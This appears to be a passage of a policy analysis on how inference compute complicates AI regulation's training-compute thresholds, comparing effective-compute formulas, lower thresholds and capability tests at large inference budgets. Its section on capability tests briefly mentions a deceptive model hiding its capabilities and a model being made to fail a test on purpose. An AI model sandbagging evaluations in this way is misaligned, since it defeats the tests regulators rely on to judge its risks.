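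Newer proposals rely less on fixed compute thresholds. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals from late 2026, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow or restrict the inputs to developing frontier models. A limit on capability growth could cover gains from inference if the agency measured capability at large inference budgets. A limit on development inputs would probably not cover the compute that customers use.

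### Effective compute in company policies and a draft law

AI companies were quicker than legislators to use effective compute. Heim and Koessler cite policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of how a company can use it to decide when to test a model. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's called for them after a doubling.

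Counting inference would make such triggers much easier to reach. If inference has 0.7 times the weight of training, a model gains a fourfold increase (0.6 OOMs) from 0.86 OOMs of inference, or about seven times as many tokens per task. A doubling requires less than three times as many tokens. Extended thinking lengthened Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by 10 to 20 times, so turning it on would have set off either trigger without any new training.

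This could be a reasonable rule for a company, which knows its own models, decides which reasoning settings to sell, and could run one more round of tests before offering a setting that allows longer reasoning. But Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, because researchers haven't agreed on which performance measure to use, when in a model's life to apply it, or whether to allow techniques such as chain of thought. Outsiders would also need confidential information to check a company's figure. Heim and Koessler still think a standardised version could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

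Training and inference compute can be measured without a benchmark, but choosing their weights in the log-sum requires benchmarks. Disagreement over which tests to use would therefore arise when the rule is drafted rather than when each company does its calculation.

California lawmakers briefly considered a rule based on effective compute. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to do as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Long reasoning could have counted to some extent under this test, depending on how the benchmarks were run. But the draft did not specify how to run them, so developers would have had to predict their results without knowing the test conditions. The final bill replaced the test with fixed amounts of compute and money.

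### Ord's objection: models and uses of models

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord considers adding inference compute to the thresholds and expects serious problems. The main one is that training thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", whereas a threshold that includes inference would depend on how people use the model.

Suppose a law covers any system with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, and inference has a relative weight of 0.7. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is one OOM below the threshold. To reach it, the model must use 1/0.7 = 1.43 OOMs more inference than the reference budget, or about 27 times that budget. If the reference budget is 5,000 tokens per task, the model is below the threshold when it uses 100,000 tokens on a task and above it when it uses 150,000.

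Under a training threshold, the developer knows before release whether the law applies, and that doesn't change unless somebody trains the model further. In the example, the same weights fall under the law for one task but not for another, depending on a decision a customer may make months after release.

Existing legal duties don't fit this situation. A developer can't notify a regulator that some future customer will use 150,000 tokens. That customer can't secure the model's weights or test the model as thoroughly as the developer could. If the task is harmful, crossing the threshold gives little warning, because the harm may be done by the time anyone adds up the tokens.

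Erben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the AI Act. They leave inference techniques out of thresholds for developers because they expect others to adopt these techniques after release. They add that combining training compute with later inference could still be useful in some contexts.

Their reason is less convincing for models that only the developer runs. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models for long reasoning, sell it as a setting and limit the length of each answer. A law could hold them responsible for the most inference compute they offer per request. But customers can exceed that amount by sending many requests and combining the answers, so a developer can control the compute used on one request more easily than the total used on a task.

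Ord's revised version, published in October 2025, leaves out the passage about objects and uses. It concludes that inference complicates compute thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean that regulators should abandon them. The original objection still applies strongly to any rule that adds up the inference people actually use. It applies less to a rule based on how much inference a model could use, because the developer can estimate that before release.

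### Measurement, privacy and open weights

A rule based on actual use would also be hard to enforce, because a dangerous task can take very little compute compared with a training run. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion active parameters, the largest useful budget was 10¹⁸ FLOP per task, one ten-millionth of the compute used to train the model. One A100 running at full speed performs 10¹⁸ operations in less than an hour.

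Methods for checking training compute rely on training runs being large. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare a developer's figures with data from cloud companies, require those companies to identify large customers, and keep a map of large computing clusters. A customer's use of tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks is evidence of a large training run, but an hour of work on one chip would not stand out. Ord adds that companies can spread inference over many data centres more easily than training, which makes monitoring the largest sites less useful.

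A law would also have to define what counts as one task. Otherwise a user could divide a job of 10¹⁸ FLOP into 1,000 requests of 10¹⁵ FLOP each. With a reference budget of 10¹⁵ FLOP and a relative weight of 0.7, the whole job would add 2.1 to the score, but each request would add nothing. The user could also send the requests from several accounts or through several companies.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the same difficulty for know-your-customer rules, which require cloud companies to check who is renting their computers. Such rules deal with large customers who commit to long training jobs, but applying them to inference would mean dealing with huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software.

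Linking those requests creates a privacy problem. A cloud company can usually identify a training run from the amount of hardware and time, without looking at the data. But it might have to read 1,000 requests to tell whether they belong to one cyberattack or are unrelated questions. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. AI companies already count tokens for billing, so reporting the total for each account would be less intrusive. But that total measures how much a customer uses a model and is a poor guide to the compute behind any one answer.

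For models with open weights, there may be no company to count the inference compute. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware with as much inference compute as they can afford. Ord points out that high inference costs make such models less attractive for large-scale use, but are much less of a deterrent to someone who needs only a few very good answers. In Ord's example, if inference compute can make up for training compute, a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons could get the necessary performance from more models.

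### Assuming the largest useful budget

A regulator could avoid monitoring use by assuming that somebody will eventually run each model at its largest useful inference budget. This addresses Ord's objection because the rule then depends on what the model can do at that budget, which is a property of the model. The assumption also removes inference compute from the calculation.

Let T be the effective-compute threshold and u the number of OOMs of inference above the reference budget that still improve performance. A model is covered if

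log(C_tr) + (b/a) × u > log(T)

Moving the inference term to the other side gives a threshold for training compute alone:

log(C_tr) > log(T) − (b/a) × u

For an effective threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the equivalent training thresholds are:

| Useful extra inference | b/a = 0.5 | b/a = 0.7 | b/a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 10^25.5 | 10^25.3 | 10^25 |
| 2 OOMs | 10^25 | 10^24.6 | 10^24 |
| 4 OOMs | 10^24 | 10^23.2 | 10^22 |

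At a relative weight of 0.7, two useful OOMs of inference lower the threshold to 10^24.6 FLOP of training, or about 4 × 10²⁴, and four lower it to 10^23.2, or about 1.6 × 10²³. If the same u applies to every model, the log-sum measure becomes a way of choosing a lower training threshold. The regulator needs to check only training compute, and the law can keep its present wording with a smaller number.

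This still lets developers work out before training whether the law covers them, but the law then covers more models, including many that nobody will ever run at a large budget. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and none known to be above 10²⁶. They found fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10²⁴, but hundreds of models above 10²³. Those counts are old, but they show how much the law's coverage depends on u. Allowing for two OOMs would have brought in a manageable number of developers, while allowing for four could have brought in a large part of the industry.

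A single value of u also ignores differences in how much inference compute models can use. Suppose two models were each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, but one can make good use of three extra OOMs of inference and the other only one. At a relative weight of 0.7, their weighted log-sums are 26.1 and 24.7, so only the first exceeds the effective threshold. A common training threshold has to include both or neither. The regulator could estimate u separately for each model, but that would mean testing the model at larger and larger budgets until it stopped improving. Those tests would give the regulator the model's actual scores, leaving little need for a formula to predict them.

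Heim and Koessler suggest a simpler version of the same correction. They cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Regulators could account for these gains when they set a threshold and add a safety buffer of about one OOM for future improvements. At a relative weight of 0.7, this buffer would cover 1.4 OOMs of extra inference. Heim and Koessler doubt that a much larger buffer is necessary, because they don't expect such techniques to let a model skip several generations of training.

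#### What the threshold is for

Whether a regulator should lower the threshold depends on which models the threshold is meant to identify. Erben and colleagues recommend using training compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The AI Act fits this purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If longer reasoning improves all models about equally, the leading models stay in the lead, and the regulator does not need to lower the threshold to identify them.

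If a rule is meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability, though, such as helping someone build a weapon, a model that gains that capability is a problem even if other models have improved more. Ruiloba Portilla describes one such rule, an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and oversight above 10²², and ban post-training above 10²³. At a relative weight of 0.7, a model just under the 10²⁴ limit could reach an effective 10^25.4 FLOP with two useful orders of magnitude of inference, and 10^26.8 with four. As inference methods improve, the parties would have to lower the limit to keep the same level of protection.

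The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold in response to technical developments, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator only raise its threshold. Raising it would help if training became cheaper and the law began to cover harmless models, but the regulator could not lower it if inference compute made smaller models dangerous.

### Counting excess inference

The closest published proposal to a log-sum threshold comes from Pistillo and Villalobos. They recommend converting a model's inference compute above a normal level into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the model's total. They count 2 to 3 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute as about 2 of training compute for general tasks, and 5 to 6 extra orders of magnitude as 3 to 4 of training compute for mathematics and coding.

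In one example, a model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and its normal inference compute is estimated at about 10¹¹ FLOP. If a developer uses 10¹⁵ FLOP for inference instead, the increase of four orders of magnitude counts as two orders of magnitude of training compute. This brings the model's total effective compute to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe the increase from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ as 3 OOMs, but it is 4. The result can still be correct, because they say that general capabilities usually stop improving after 2 to 3 OOMs. Without that limit, the log-sum formula with a relative weight of 0.7 would give 10^26.8.

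The baseline for normal inference compute is a bigger problem. They describe it as compute per request, but they derive the figure from the square-root rule, which gives the compute for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens from this model would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP, 3 OOMs above their baseline. By their exchange rate, a 10²⁴ FLOP model would cross the EU's threshold by answering a simple question. Their rule could work only with a more realistic baseline, such as the compute for a typical answer.

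Even with a better baseline, the rule would face Ord's objection if regulators applied it to actual use. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the rule would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where inference can replace so much training that regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models. They also think the loophole may matter less than expected, because a company that replaces training with inference pays more for every request.

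### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests a way to account for inference without measuring anyone's use. A law would cover all models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training. It would also cover models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, if their post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference.

Both conditions concern the model, and the developer knows before release whether it meets them. At a relative weight of 0.7, the gap of 2 OOMs between the thresholds corresponds to 2.9 OOMs of inference, or about 720 times the reference budget. Most techniques span fewer OOMs than that, so a regulator that expected only two useful OOMs of inference could set the lower threshold at 10^24.6 instead.

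For example, Ord's lower threshold would cover DeepSeek-R1 (about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training) because it reasons at length, but not an ordinary chatbot with the same training compute.

In his revised report, Ord warns that this design would add complexity and blur the clear lines that make current thresholds effective. Training for long reasoning is a matter of degree, so the law would need a test for how much is enough. If an open-weight model had no such training at release, someone else could add it later, perhaps for a small fraction of the original cost. Once most capable models are trained to reason, the lower threshold would apply to most of them, and the rule would be close to a single threshold of 10²⁴.

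Pistillo and Villalobos propose a similar arrangement for distillation and other techniques that reuse an existing model. These techniques can reduce the training compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, so the threshold for models that use them would be ten times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁵ in the US. A separate threshold for each technique is more precise than one low threshold for all models, but it gives developers a reason to argue about which techniques they used.

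### Separate limits on inference

A law could regulate inference directly instead of converting it into training compute. For example, it could limit the tokens available for one request or require companies to identify customers who use unusually large amounts of inference compute. Lawmakers would not need to set a relative weight, and the duty would fall on the company that runs the model, which can at least see the requests.

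The limit is hard to choose. In AISI's security tests, some tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens, but harmless software projects can need as many. A limit low enough to stop a serious cyberattack would therefore stop useful work too, unless the company also considered what the customer was doing, which would bring back the privacy problem.

Existing proposals for governing AI at the inference stage include verifying how a company runs a model, controlling what agents can do, and monitoring a model's written reasoning. Ansari surveys 20 methods, divides them into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-level scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use.

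Ansari's top rating means that a major company already uses the underlying technology, which doesn't show that it would be reliable enough to enforce a law. The ratings apply only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Ansari finds no measure adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, although controls in the surrounding platform may remain.

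The ratings depend partly on judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 measures, agreed with Ansari on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two, which is reasonable agreement for a small sample. The survey is therefore better evidence that companies could start to govern inference on their own platforms than that governments could enforce a limit on everyone.

Ansari thinks training thresholds are still useful for finding models that deserve attention and doesn't propose to drop them, but argues that they don't govern what happens once a model is in use.

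### Capability tests at large inference budgets

A more direct alternative is to test what a model can do with plenty of inference compute. Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on such tests and less on proxies like training compute. The AI Act would permit this because it allows the European Commission to designate a model based on its capabilities, even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. Ord notes that California's SB 53 does not allow such a change.

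Tests can capture differences that no common formula can, such as when a model gains a lot from long reasoning in cybersecurity but very little in biology. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer can make a model fail a test on purpose, which are weaknesses that made compute attractive to regulators. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in a prompt can change the result and that it is difficult to prove a model lacks a capability. Companies can also choose favourable tests, and a deceptive model could hide what it can do. Erben and colleagues note that the tested model may not match the version the company later releases. They suggest reducing some of these problems with a varied set of benchmarks and fixed rules for prompts and timing.

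A fixed rule for the inference budget should be part of this, and here the log-sum measure could help. If a regulator is worried about capabilities equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP of training, it can calculate how much inference a smaller model would need to reach them:

extra OOMs of inference = (26 − log(C_tr)) / (b/a)

At a relative weight of 0.7, a 10²⁵ FLOP model needs about 27 times the reference budget and a 10²⁴ FLOP model needs about 720 times. With a reference budget of 5,000 tokens, these are about 130,000 and 3.6 million tokens per task, both well within the range AISI has used.

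The regulator would then use the formula only to set how much inference compute to use in testing, and would assign duties based on the results. If the 10²⁴ FLOP model stopped improving long before 3.6 million tokens, the regulator would have evidence that the higher score overstated its capability. An error in the weight would do less damage than in a legal threshold, because it would make the test too short or too expensive but would not by itself classify the model. The regulator would still have to repeat the test when better agent software or new ways of selecting answers appeared.

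### Training compute as a first filter

Testing every model at large budgets would be expensive, so a regulator must choose which ones to test. Heim and Koessler argue that training-compute thresholds should be used to make this choice. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer has to adopt. Temporary safeguards could apply from the start if the developer could remove them once they proved unnecessary.

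A threshold used this way can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, because a false alarm subjects the developer to a round of tests rather than a ban. Heim and Koessler would not use effective compute or capability tests in this first step because regulators can't measure them easily or early enough.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues against relying on compute even this much in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In Erben and colleagues' summary, she says that the link between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, with smaller models often beating larger ones. She also says that the numbers 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ have no clear scientific basis and that fixed thresholds soon go out of date. She adds that the policies ignore data quality and better optimisation, and don't explain how to measure compute for newer kinds of model.

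Erben and colleagues accept several of these points but think regulators can deal with them. The AI Act already allows the Commission to designate smaller models that have dangerous capabilities. Hardware-based estimates work for any kind of model, and regular reviews can keep the threshold up to date. The threshold doesn't need to mark the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous if the goal is to find the 10 to 20 leading models.

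Inference strengthens Hooker's argument about the link between compute and capability, because two models with the same training compute can perform very differently at different inference budgets. But Hooker's other criticisms apply even more to a log-sum threshold. It would replace one debatable number with at least three: the threshold, the relative weight and the reference budget, and a cap would add a fourth. All of them could go out of date, and the inference term would be harder to measure than the training term.

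Ruiloba Portilla also favours keeping training thresholds, because models with more training compute kept their lead at every token budget, but wants regulators to keep tracking how much inference can add to capability. The public results behind this view didn't capture the effect of repeated sampling.

Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about developers who use inference to make training data. A model that reasons at length could write good examples for a new model to learn from, and the process could repeat. Developers are already choosing models that need less compute to run. Relative to the size that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for their training compute, models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months. The data show that the conditions for this loop are in place, but not whether developers are using it.

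A training threshold can cover part of this process if it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the AI Act does. But Ord points out that the Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could improve a model this way and use it internally while outsiders knew little about its capabilities. Requiring companies to report capabilities during development could solve that problem, but counting more inference in the threshold would not.

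The main weakness of a first filter is that nobody tests the models it misses. A 10²⁴ FLOP model that is dangerous only at a large inference budget won't get the evaluation that would reveal the danger. To catch such models, a regulator has to set the filter low, perhaps near 10^24.6 FLOP if it expects two useful OOMs of inference and its concern begins at an effective 10²⁶. It can then use tests at large inference budgets to exempt the harmless models from further duties.
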